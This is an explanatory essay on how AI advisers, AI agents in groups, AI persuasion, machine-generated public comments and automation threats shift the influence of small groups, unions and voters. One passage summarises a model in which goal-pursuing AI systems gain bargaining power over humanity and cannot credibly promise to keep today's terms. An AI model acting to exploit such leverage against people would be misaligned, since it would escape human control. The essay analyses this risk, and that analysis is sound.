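Advice can make a person rely more on the adviser even if it recommends what the person would have done anyway. An auditor who looks only for advice that changed a decision would miss this. SKAI may therefore have no influence on the directors it agrees with, or they may be getting used to following it, and the published accounts don't show which is true. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

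The fund intends to rely on AI well beyond one board seat. According to Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*, Nurlan Zhakupov, then head of the fund's management, told the government that within two years AI would take part in 70 percent of management decisions. SKAI is also the name of a wider system that includes a platform for production and financial data from the fund's companies, so a director who checks SKAI's recommendation against those data might be less independent of it than she thinks.

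### Experiments with AI members in groups

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested how a group's behaviour changes as the share of AI agents in it grows. Each group had 24 members. In every round, the two members of each random pair independently described the same abstract shape in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score that determined their pay. Members did not know how many of the others were AI agents. After 40 rounds, the researchers measured how similar the group's descriptions had become.

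The effect varied unevenly as the share of agents grew. Similarity was 0.695 in the all-human group. Compared with that group, it was 8 percent higher when agents made up 12.5 percent of the group, 23.1 percent lower at one third, and 14.5 percent lower at one half. At 75 percent, it rose to 0.725. When agents made up at least one third of the group, humans moved towards the agents' initial wording more than agents moved towards the humans' wording.

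The groups with the fewest agents and those with the most agreed about equally strongly, but on different kinds of description. With few agents, people settled on comparisons, such as to a sitting rabbit. With many, the group listed triangles and squares, and the human members reported less agreement with the final description. As with SKAI's votes, an observer could not tell from the strong agreement who had led the group to it.

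The agents had influence because they began with more similar descriptions than the humans did and changed them less. With agents as one third of the group, Chen and colleagues also tried a smaller model that could not keep its wording stable. The group's similarity rose from 0.534 to 0.725, close to the level of the human-led group. Agents told to stick to their own wording lowered similarity by a further 9.6 percent and had more influence on the descriptions' ideas relative to their vocabulary. The number of AI members therefore doesn't reliably indicate their influence unless one also knows how alike and how persistent they are.

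The exact shares of agents at which the pattern changed deserve little weight. The numbers of participants imply only one group for each share, so some of the differences could come from the particular people in each group, and the group with 75 percent agents had just six humans. The researchers also report that agents making up a third of the group contributed 60.7 percent of the final words, which sounds like more than it is, because their formula adjusts for group size and 50 percent would mean a contribution in proportion to the agents' numbers. More importantly, the participants all wanted to match one another, so none of them had the reason to resist that council members have when they disagree about staffing.

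Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, studied how opinions spread on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, a question on which people could disagree. Participants occupied the 25 positions of a grid. They chose the neighbour's statement that the group would most likely accept, then reworded it for the next participants. After eight rounds, a polarisation index based on the variance of opinions was 0.45 in the all-human network and 0.20 in a network that was half human and half AI. Statements denying the link disappeared entirely from the mixed network, so a drop in polarisation can mean that one side of a disagreement has been lost.

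Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these two networks only once and call their results preliminary. They ran an all-AI network 21 times under the same instructions, and their reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 in final polarisation between runs. If networks with humans vary as much, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.25. The all-AI runs give firmer evidence that instructions matter. Agents told to express their own opinion ended with an average polarisation of 0.57, compared with 0.36 for agents told to find what the group would accept. Whoever writes the instructions for AI members can therefore affect how much disagreement remains.

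### Better-informed votes and diverse advisers

The main argument for AI advice is that it helps people vote for what actually serves their aims. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied AI advice in individual decisions. Its 348 participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or the outcome of a speed date. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right exactly 70 percent of the time, and a language model explained its predictions. The participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time.

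Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7 percent with three advisers and 70.6 percent with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

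Better individual votes don't always produce better collective decisions. Suppose a council question has a right answer, and each of the seven members finds it 64 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 78 percent of the time, because the members' errors partly cancel out. If all seven follow one adviser who is right 70 percent of the time, each votes better than before, but the council is right only 70 percent of the time. If each member followed a different adviser with the same accuracy, and the advisers' errors were independent, the majority would be right about 87 percent of the time.

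A common adviser that was right 95 percent of the time would be more accurate than any of these arrangements, and AI systems may reach that level on technical questions. Real colleagues also make many of the same errors, so the 78 percent figure is optimistic. Accuracy is therefore a strong argument for following a common adviser on questions such as whether a machine is safe. It is a weaker argument on questions such as how to divide savings between wages and equipment, because the members want different things and no adviser can be right for all of them.

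Diverse advisers offer some protection against both shared errors and blocs. Tsuchiya and Baba found that when most of a three-adviser panel was wrong, participants whose first answer was right kept it more often if they saw one adviser dissent. On the income task, they kept it 60 percent of the time with a dissenter and 21 percent with a unanimous panel. The figures were 75 and 42 percent for reoffending, and 65 and 32 percent for dating. More disagreement was not always better, because when a panel of five split three to two, advice no longer improved accuracy on any task.

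Tsuchiya and Baba chose models that were equally accurate but made different predictions. An organisation that buys several AI advisers can't assume they will differ in this way, because the products may share a model or training data. If two council members follow one adviser and two follow another, the workforce is decisive only when the advisers disagree. If the advisers agree on nine questions out of ten, the workforce is decisive on only one. The workforce gains more influence from a single member who studies the questions and votes independently of the others. It is then decisive half the time, even if the other three always follow the same system.

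## AI persuasion and machine-written public comment

An AI adviser affects the people who make a decision, but AI can also affect the voters who choose them and the public comments they read. A campaign that persuades enough voters in a close vote can prevent a group from getting the result it wants. A campaign can also mislead officials about what the public wants by making objectors seem more numerous than they are. Software that filters or summarises comments can leave a group's view out of what officials read. In each case, the group can still vote, testify and write letters.

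### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

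The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The most successful could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion about 13 points more than the control conversation did, far more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
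|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them afterward.

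AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A group with the more accurate case can therefore lose to an opponent who makes more claims.

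In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence. AI was therefore also better at changing behaviour, though only with very little money at stake.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

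### From a laboratory effect to an election

Agreement with a policy can rise by 13 points without 13 percent of voters changing their vote. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI agents persuaded voters, mainly with relevant facts, but these were also controlled studies. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters a campaign can reach and how soon afterward they vote.

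Suppose, generously, that each point of agreement becomes one extra vote per hundred people contacted. In an electorate of a million, a campaign whose AI talks to 2 percent of voters would then gain 2,600 votes. The other side would lose the same number, so the margin would change by 5,200. Canvassers who reached the same 20,000 people would change it by about 2,800. A campaign heading for a defeat by 4,000 votes would therefore win with AI but still lose with canvassers. If the conversations took place many months before the election, AI would change the margin by only about 800.

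The number of voters reached matters more than persuasive skill in this calculation. The professional canvassers in the experiment cost £140 an hour, and a person can hold only a few conversations in that time. If AI's lower cost let the campaign talk to 20 percent of voters, the margin would change by 52,000 votes, or 5.2 percent of the total. A change that large could stop a group from deciding many contests it could previously have decided, as happened to the group of 50 when the other voters' lean moved from 50 to 55 percent.

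These figures are higher than a real campaign would achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would give to a stranger's text message. Participants also heard only one side in each conversation. In a contested election, an opponent with similar tools could win back some of the same voters, so a group loses the most influence when only its opponents can afford to reach people.

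### Why a persuader may keep the public divided

A government that expects to change its mind might have a reason to stop at a bare majority even if more support costs nothing, unlike a campaign that only wants to win one vote. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for one of two policies in each period and does not know which it will want in the next. The elite can pay to change public opinion, but larger shifts cost disproportionately more.

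Suppose the elite gains 1 in each of two periods if it gets its preferred policy, and moving a share x of the public costs it 10x². Policy A has 70 percent support. The elite wants A now, but there is an even chance that it will want policy B in the second period. If it does nothing now, switching to B will require moving 20 percent of the public at a cost of 0.4, so the expected cost is 0.2. If it instead lowers support for A to about 63 percent now, it pays 0.04 today and expects to pay 0.09 later, for a total of 0.13. The elite therefore saves money by weakening support for a policy it currently favours.

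Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards 50 percent, where changing policy costs least. Lower persuasion costs make the elite intervene more. If persuasion cost 50x² in the example, the elite would leave support at 70 percent and give up on B, because reversing the majority would cost 2 and gain only 1.

The result changes in the second version of the model, where two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is then also easy for the next government to win over, so the elite in power may prefer a majority too large for its rival to find worth overturning. If shifting opinion by x costs 10x², that majority is about 82 percent; at 50x², 64 percent is enough. Below 4x², even a unanimous public is worth winning over. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, large majorities can last when costs are high,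 but low costs lead back to an even split.

Both outcomes can leave a small group without influence. A large, stable majority doesn't need its votes. When opinion is evenly split, the elite in the model adjusts it just before each decision and can replace the group's votes at little cost, so the group can lose the decisive role it would often have in a close contest. The group's position then resembles that of the shareholders in Listokin's study, whose opponents could respond to the running count.

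Kunievsky's cost function for persuasion covers both messages and payments to pivotal groups. A pivotal group has leverage when a government must win its votes with concessions. If AI messages become cheaper than concessions, the group may lose this leverage even though the government still needs a majority. The model is purely theoretical, and only the elite in power can change opinion in it, so it leaves out unions, newspapers and anyone else who might argue back.

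### The South Coast air-quality vote

Officials who aren't facing an election often judge public opinion by the comments they receive. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered Rules 1111 and 1121, which were meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules, described in Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, would have required zero-emission models to make up 30 percent of manufacturers' sales in 2027, 50 percent in 2029 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid a fee of $100 per gas furnace and $50 per gas water heater within those targets, rising to $500 and $250 for units beyond them. The district projected that the rules would prevent 2,490 premature deaths and 10,200 cases of asthma.

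Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, a company that sells advocacy campaign software it calls "AI-powered". An agenda item usually attracts fewer than ten comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and didn't tell the newspaper who had paid for it. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules.

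It is uncertain whether AI wrote any of the comments. CiviClick offers AI tools for composing letters, and the newspaper first reported that the company's AI-powered platform had generated the comments. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, then denied that the campaign had used AI to write them. He declined to explain how the company had produced them, citing confidentiality agreements.

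The number of named senders who agreed to take part is also uncertain. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff contacted 172 of them and received five replies. Two people confirmed they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Clevinger suggested that the three might have forgotten. But the staff had other grounds for suspicion, including an email that thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

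The number of comments would have been misleading even if every one was genuine. Clevinger said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people from the company's database of advocates. If each comment came from a different person, about 4 percent of those contacted responded, and they made up roughly 0.1 percent of the district's residents. A board member used to getting fewer than ten comments could easily mistake 20,000 emails for widespread public opposition. Supporters of the rules could still write and testify, but they would have looked like a tiny minority.

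### Whether the comments changed the result

The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five on 6 June 2025, then voted 7–4 to consider less strict options. Under *Health and Safety Code section 40424* (Public.Law), the board can act only if a majority of its members vote yes. The exception for two or more vacant seats could not have applied, because twelve of the thirteen members voted. The rules needed seven yes votes and received five, so two opponents would have had to switch, or one if the thirteenth member had also voted yes.

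The comments therefore changed the outcome only if they persuaded at least two of the seven opponents to vote no, or one if they also kept the thirteenth member from voting for the rules. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that CiviClick's platform had made "the ultimate difference", but the article also advertised his campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article, treats the comments as fake and argues that they seem to have worked. None of these accounts identifies a member who changed position because of the comments.

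Two board members, Janet Nguyen and Carlos Rodriguez, gave a different explanation in Orange County's *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025). They credited the cost to households, their own efforts to rally opposition, and the more than 250 people who they said spoke against the rules. They estimated that replacing appliances and rewiring a home would cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Their count of opponents is too high, since Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that about 250 people on both sides took part in the meeting.

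Nguyen and Rodriguez also wrote that they had known "immediately" that their constituents opposed the rules, months before the vote. The emails are unlikely to have converted either of them. If both voted no, as their statement implies, the comments would have had to win over two of the other five opponents to change the outcome. In Riverside County's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), one of those five, Perez, gave the burden on homeowners and small businesses as his reason. Public explanations can omit motives, but his is consistent with a decision unrelated to the emails.

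Other pressures on the board make the comments' effect harder to isolate. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. The US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. Nguyen and Rodriguez say the board had not rejected a regulation recommended by its staff in more than 25 years, so the rejection was unusual, but the comments were only one of several unusual circumstances. Evidence of how each member intended to vote before the emails arrived would help show whether the emails mattered.

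In February 2026, soon after the newspaper's report, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a similar request in March from 22 state and local elected officials. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun.

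The officials' letter also covers a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents denied sending comments submitted in their names against local air-quality rules. The campaign used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. As in Los Angeles, the timing doesn't show that the comments caused the regulators' recommendation.

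### What officials read

No official can read 20,000 comments closely, and agencies have begun to use AI to sort them. Summaries save time, but they can magnify the effect of a mass campaign. Suppose 1,000 residents comment on plans for a new station, including 100 wheelchair users who object that a ramp is too steep. A campaign then adds 19,000 comments about the cost. The ramp's share of the comments falls from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. A summary that lists only themes raised in at least 5 percent of comments would now omit the ramp, although the same 100 people still object to it.

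Removing duplicates before counting would solve this problem if the 19,000 letters were identical, but it works less well if AI words each one differently. A better summary would list every distinct objection, including rare ones, and report separately how many people raised it. Researchers could test an AI summariser by adding a known number of minority objections to a set of comments and measuring how often they appear in its summary.

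Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied whether people accept a decision that goes against them. In their system, an AI interviewer asks participants about their lives and their views on workplace policies such as a higher minimum wage. A language model picks out relevant experiences and predicts how strongly each person supports a proposal. Participants then see everyone's predicted position on a chart and hear recordings from three people chosen to represent different positions. Selecting by position guarantees some exposure to minority views, whereas selecting the most common themes could leave them out.

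In an experiment with 181 people, every participant saw decisions that contradicted their stated preferences. Those who used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust in the process and a better understanding of other people's views, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The experiment shows that people can feel better about a process without having any more influence over its result, so an agency can't use participants' satisfaction to show that it has taken their views into account. The experiment did not test whether AI summaries under-report minorities.

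### Cheaper participation and identity checks

The same tools can help the people officials used to hear from least. A tenants' association that can't afford a lawyer could use AI to understand a technical rule and write a detailed objection. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, points out that online comments already let people with caring duties, shift work or disabilities take part. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

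AI helps a poor group most when its members have something to say but little time or skill to write it. It doesn't give the group a contact list of half a million people or the money to reach them. A richer opponent can buy the list, pay to reach the people on it, and use the same writing tools. Even when all groups have equal access to AI, the companies that supply it keep power because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

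If everyone can produce thousands of letters, officials may stop paying attention to them. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that the effort of commenting used to show officials how much people cared. When commenting takes no effort, officials can learn less from a genuine letter by a worried resident. Groups that relied on letters then have no other way to reach officials, while groups with lobbyists can meet them privately.

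Cabaldon has proposed SB 1159, a bill that would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI. The bill would be hard to apply, since the South Coast district could not establish whether AI had written the 20,000 emails it received. It could also penalise residents who use AI to write in a second language. Checking who sent a comment is more practical than checking how they wrote it, and it addresses the complaint of the three people who knew nothing about the emails sent in their names.

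The district is considering human verification for every submission. Asking people to confirm their comments later risks excluding genuine ones. When the district contacted 172 people, only two confirmed their comments. At that rate, counting only confirmed comments would have left about 230 of the 20,000 and probably excluded most of the genuine ones. Requiring senders to open an email link when they submit a comment would exclude fewer people. Asking for a postcode, which Hickler prefers because it is less intrusive, would discourage even fewer, but it would not stop a campaign that already has real residents' names and addresses.

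Stricter checks, such as identity documents, would make impersonation harder but also deter people who worry about their privacy or fear a data leak. Those people may belong to the groups that online comment was meant to include. Identity checks also would not have revealed that a paid campaign had contacted half a million people to obtain the comments. To learn this, an agency would have to ask organisers of mass submissions who paid them and how many people they approached. It could then interpret 20,000 comments as a 4 percent response to a campaign.

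## Bargaining power when AI improves the other side's fallback

When a union and an employer negotiate over pay, each can refuse the other's terms but can't impose its own. A strike puts less pressure on the employer if an AI system can keep the business running.

### How fallbacks determine pay

Economists often analyse such negotiations with a model that John Nash published in 1950. The gains from agreement are what the two sides can produce together minus the sum of their fallbacks (what each gets if talks fail). Neither side will accept less than its fallback, so the two sides negotiate over how to divide the gains.

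Nash's solution is the division that makes the two sides' gains, multiplied together, as large as possible. If they are dividing money, this means an equal split. Ehud Kalai's version of 1977 adds a bargaining weight for advantages that the fallbacks leave out, such as patience. If w is the workforce's weight, between 0 and 1, then:

workforce's pay = its fallback + w × (joint product − both fallbacks)

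Suppose workers and their employer together produce 100 a month. During a strike, the workers get 20 a month from a strike fund and casual work, and the employer earns nothing. The gains from agreement are therefore 80 a month. With equal bargaining weights, each side gets 40 on top of its strike income, so the workers receive 60 and the employer 40.

The employer then buys an AI system that could do enough of the work during a strike to earn the employer 60. The gains from agreement fall to 20, and the workforce receives 20 + 10 = 30. If the system also raises the joint product to 120, the gains are 40 and the workforce receives 40.

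| Situation | Joint product | Employer's fallback | Workforce receives | Employer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| AI can replace strikers | 100 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| AI can replace strikers and raises output | 120 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| AI raises output but can't replace strikers | 120 | 0 | 70 | 50 |

The workers have the same right to refuse in every row. Without AI, a refusal costs the employer the 40 it would have received under a deal. In the second row, a refusal costs the employer only 10, because it earns 60 during a strike and would have received 70 under a deal.

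With equal weights, workers lose half a unit for each unit added to the employer's fallback and gain half a unit for each unit added to the joint product. They therefore gain only if AI adds more to the joint product than to what the employer can earn without them. With an employer's fallback of 60, the joint product would have to reach 160 for workers to get back to 60. If the fallback reached 80 and the joint product stayed at 100, they would earn no more at work than on strike.

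If the AI supplier instead charged 30 for covering a strike, the employer's fallback would be 30 and the workforce would receive 45. The workers' own fallback could also shrink, for instance if other local employers bought the same system and stopped offering casual work. If their fallback dropped from 20 to 10, the workers in the second row would receive 25.

### Wages under the threat of automation

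No strike takes place in this example, because both sides prefer a deal. Pay still halves, even though the AI system may never be used. Leduc and Liu (2021), in *Robots or Workers?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, include this effect in a model of the American economy. They argue that the threat of automation can restrain wages "even if robots are not actually adopted".

In Leduc and Liu's model, a firm with an unfilled job draws a random cost of automating it each quarter. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a robot. Otherwise it advertises the job, and if it finds a worker, the two bargain over the wage by Nash's rule. The firm's fallback is the value of leaving the job vacant, which includes the option of automating it later. When automation becomes more profitable, that fallback rises and the wage falls, even for workers whose jobs no firm ever automates.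 Leduc and Liu describe this as a loss of bargaining power, but the worker's bargaining weight stays at 0.5 and only the firm's fallback changes.

The threat of automation is greatest in economic booms, when a shortage of applicants would otherwise put workers in their strongest position to win higher pay. The shortage also makes automation more attractive to employers, which holds wages back.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data from 1985 to 2018, when the number of vacancies per unemployed person fluctuated about 37 times as much as real wages. Without automation, that ratio fell to about 9 in the model, a drop of roughly three quarters. A secondary summary of their 2023 revision, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, reports a drop of 36 percent.

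The share of national income that goes to workers fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2018. In *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), Leduc and Liu estimated that it would have been around 59.5 percent if the degree of automation had remained at its long-run average, so automation would explain about half of the fall. This estimate includes the effect of robots that firms install as well as the effect of the threat to automate. In the paper's 2021 version, robots produce about 32 percent of output in the long run.

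Workers also gain some jobs in the model. A firm takes less risk in creating a job if it can automate the job when it fails to fill it, so firms create more jobs, and people get some of them. Leduc and Liu conclude that automation held down wages but raised total employment.

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019), an unpublished study, provides more direct evidence. It compared American wages with an index of how easily each occupation could be automated, and found that the threat of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology. The effect was larger where unions were stronger.

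The effect on unions follows from Nash's formula. A workforce with a weight of 0.75 would receive 80 without AI and 35 once the employer could earn 60 during a strike, a loss of 45. With a weight of 0.25, it would go from 40 to 25, a loss of 15. A stronger union still earns more after the change, but it loses more because it had a larger share of the gains. Arnoud's result is a correlation, however, and occupations that are easy to automate may pay less for other reasons, such as falling demand for what they produce.

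### What leverage consists of

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a preprint from November 2026, goes further and considers the case where one side hardly needs the other. It models bargaining between humanity and a population of AI systems that pursue their own goals. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni takes the other party to be the people who control it. An employer with an AI system is one example, so the model is also relevant to workplaces.

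People have two sources of leverage in the model. They can withhold something the other side depends on, or they can impose costs on it if bargaining fails. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the other side can produce without them, and γ the cost they can impose, as a fraction of the same output. If the other side doesn't care about their welfare, the largest share it will concede is:

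(1 − θ) + γ

An employer that can earn 60 out of 100 during a strike has a θ of 0.6, so it will never pay more than 40. If the strikers could also persuade customers to stay away, costing the employer 10, the employer would pay up to 50. Under equal weights, the strikers' actual pay would rise from 30 to 35.

The formula doesn't include the other side's capability, so a system that doubles output both with and without the workers leaves θ unchanged. A union should therefore worry less about how capable an employer's AI is than about which tasks still require its members. Capability does matter for the costs that people can impose, because a boycott that costs 10 is a smaller fraction of a larger output.

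Mohseni also shows why a voluntary agreement can leave people worse off than before. Bargaining guarantees each side only its fallback, which need not match what that side had before AI arrived. The workers who accept 30 do better than they would on strike, and no output is wasted, but they receive half of the 60 they once earned. As the other side's bargaining weight approaches 1, what people receive approaches the larger of their fallback and the minimum that keeps them supplying what the other side needs. Whether 60 is the right standard for judging the new deal is a separate question about harm.

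Mohseni proves that when several identical groups can each provide an input, each group receives only its fallback, however much the buyer depends on the input. If two workforces with fallbacks of 20 could each do the whole job, each would offer to work for slightly less than the other until pay fell to 20. A union prevents this by bargaining for both workforces at once, but it has no such agreement with a company that sells an AI system able to do the same work.

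Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that people will lose their leverage, and these results describe what happens once they do. Specifically, he assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people, people can do less damage relative to its output, its bargaining weight grows, and a breakdown in bargaining hurts people more. He accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, which would keep AI dependent on people. His stronger conclusion, that only near-perfect alignment with human welfare could protect people once they lose their leverage, also requires that no amount of resources would satisfy the AI's goals.

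In the model, as people's leverage shrinks, the side that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. People who foresee this may stop AI development even when both sides could gain from continuing. A binding commitment avoids that loss, but people have to obtain it while they still have leverage.

Unions face a similar choice. In the example, a union that blocked the AI system would keep its 60, and the employer would keep 40. A contract that allowed AI in normal production but not as a replacement for strikers would give the workers 70 and the employer 50, as in the last row of the table. The employer would prefer this to a complete ban, but it would get 80 with no restriction, so it has little reason to sign unless the union can still make a refusal expensive.

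### Strikes and contracts in 2026

Several American disputes in 2026 followed this pattern, as unions sought written limits on AI before employers could use it to replace their members. In March, about 2,400 mental health professionals at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care company, held a one-day strike in Northern California. Associated Press' *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* (2026) reports that more than 23,000 nurses joined them. Kaiser didn't use AI for therapy, but the union feared the technology would soon be good enough to tempt Kaiser to do so. Kaiser denied that it was replacing therapists.

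Kaiser used AI to transcribe and take notes on patient conversations, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI* (2026). A member of the union's bargaining team told the newspaper that the company was preparing to need fewer clinicians. The strike shows that the prospect of replacement can shape a negotiation before a replacement exists. It doesn't show that the threat lowered anyone's pay. The union was also resisting cuts to the time therapists could spend on notes and messages.

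Journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, walked out for 24 hours in April. Their union had been negotiating a first contract since late 2023, and TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations* reports that management refused to restrict the replacement of jobs with AI. Management also refused the union's terms on pay and job security. The company said it had never laid anyone off and it was too soon to know how AI would affect its work. In WTOP News' *Growing more complex by the day* (2026), a spokesman argued against freezing editorial decisions in a contract that would last for years. The company instead proposed larger severance packages if AI led to layoffs.

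Severance, if large enough, can protect pay as effectively as a ban. Suppose the employer in the example could permanently replace its workforce after failed talks but would owe severance of 10. The employer's fallback drops from 60 to 50, the workers' rises from 20 to 30, and their pay under a deal rises from 30 to 40. Severance of 30 would restore their pay to 60. But severance doesn't help workers if the employer uses AI only to get through a strike, or if it leaves jobs unfilled when people retire.

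Most American news unions still have no such protection. According to WTOP News, 57 of the 283 contracts that the NewsGuild had negotiated mentioned AI. Common Dreams' *MS NOW Workers Set to Strike Amid Contract Fight* (2026) reports that more than 84 percent of union members at the television network MS NOW had pledged to strike as their contract neared its 3 December expiry, and that their demands included protection against AI layoffs.

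Nurses have won some contract protections against AI. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) describes a new contract that includes them at Allegheny General Hospital. A dispute in New York suggests that such terms depend heavily on enforcement. Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* reports that nurses at several of the city's hospitals struck for 41 days early in the year and won a three-year contract that included safeguards against AI. On 28 May one of the employers, Montefiore in the Bronx, told 12 of its nurses that it was eliminating their jobs.

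The 12 nurses had reviewed patients' records to show insurers that care was necessary. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, says in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) that when they returned from the strike, they had to use a tool from Datavant, which describes its product as an AI platform. The nurses assumed the tool was there to clear the backlog from the strike, she says, but managers told them to keep using it after the backlog was gone. If Shuler is right, the strike gave the hospital an occasion to introduce the software that she believes replaced her.

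The union calls the layoffs a breach of the new contract. Montefiore denies replacing the nurses with Datavant's tool, which it describes as a nonclinical program for paperwork. Shuler wrote in Bronx Times' *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that’s not good for patients* that two doctors and the software had taken over the work, so even by her account the software didn't do the job alone. The union also tried to put public pressure on the hospital. Bronx politicians joined its press conference on 1 July, as Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) reports, but the hospital went ahead with the layoffs.

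Timing is also at issue at Yale University, where clerical and technical workers have a right to 90 days' notice of certain technological changes. Their unions allege in a report that the university introduced an AI tool called Clarity without that notice, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026). Advance notice lets a union negotiate while the employer still relies on the old way of working, before a running system strengthens the employer's fallback.

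These disputes don't show how much leverage workers have lost. Estimating that would require comparing pay settlements for similar workforces at employers with and without a usable substitute, and knowing how much pay each union gave up to get its AI clauses.

### How far AI can replace workers

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's national federation of unions, argued in *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (July 2026) that workers were in a stronger position than talk of mass replacement implied. It noted that only one in six British firms was taking up AI and that large productivity gains had not appeared. Outside software engineering, many workers hid their use of AI from employers for fear of being given more work. Ford had rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. The TUC concluded that employers need workers' knowledge to make AI useful, and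 that workers should demand a share of the gains while employers still need that knowledge.

The last row of the table shows this case in the bargaining example. If AI raises output to 120 only when workers help to run it, and earns nothing during a strike, the workers can expect 70. Some evidence from Yale fits the TUC's account. An assistant in the physics department told Connecticut Public that AI tools wrote "word salad" emails and often doubled clerical workers' tasks. But a library assistant there said that new AI tools competed directly with her work, so workers' bargaining position can differ between jobs at the same employer.

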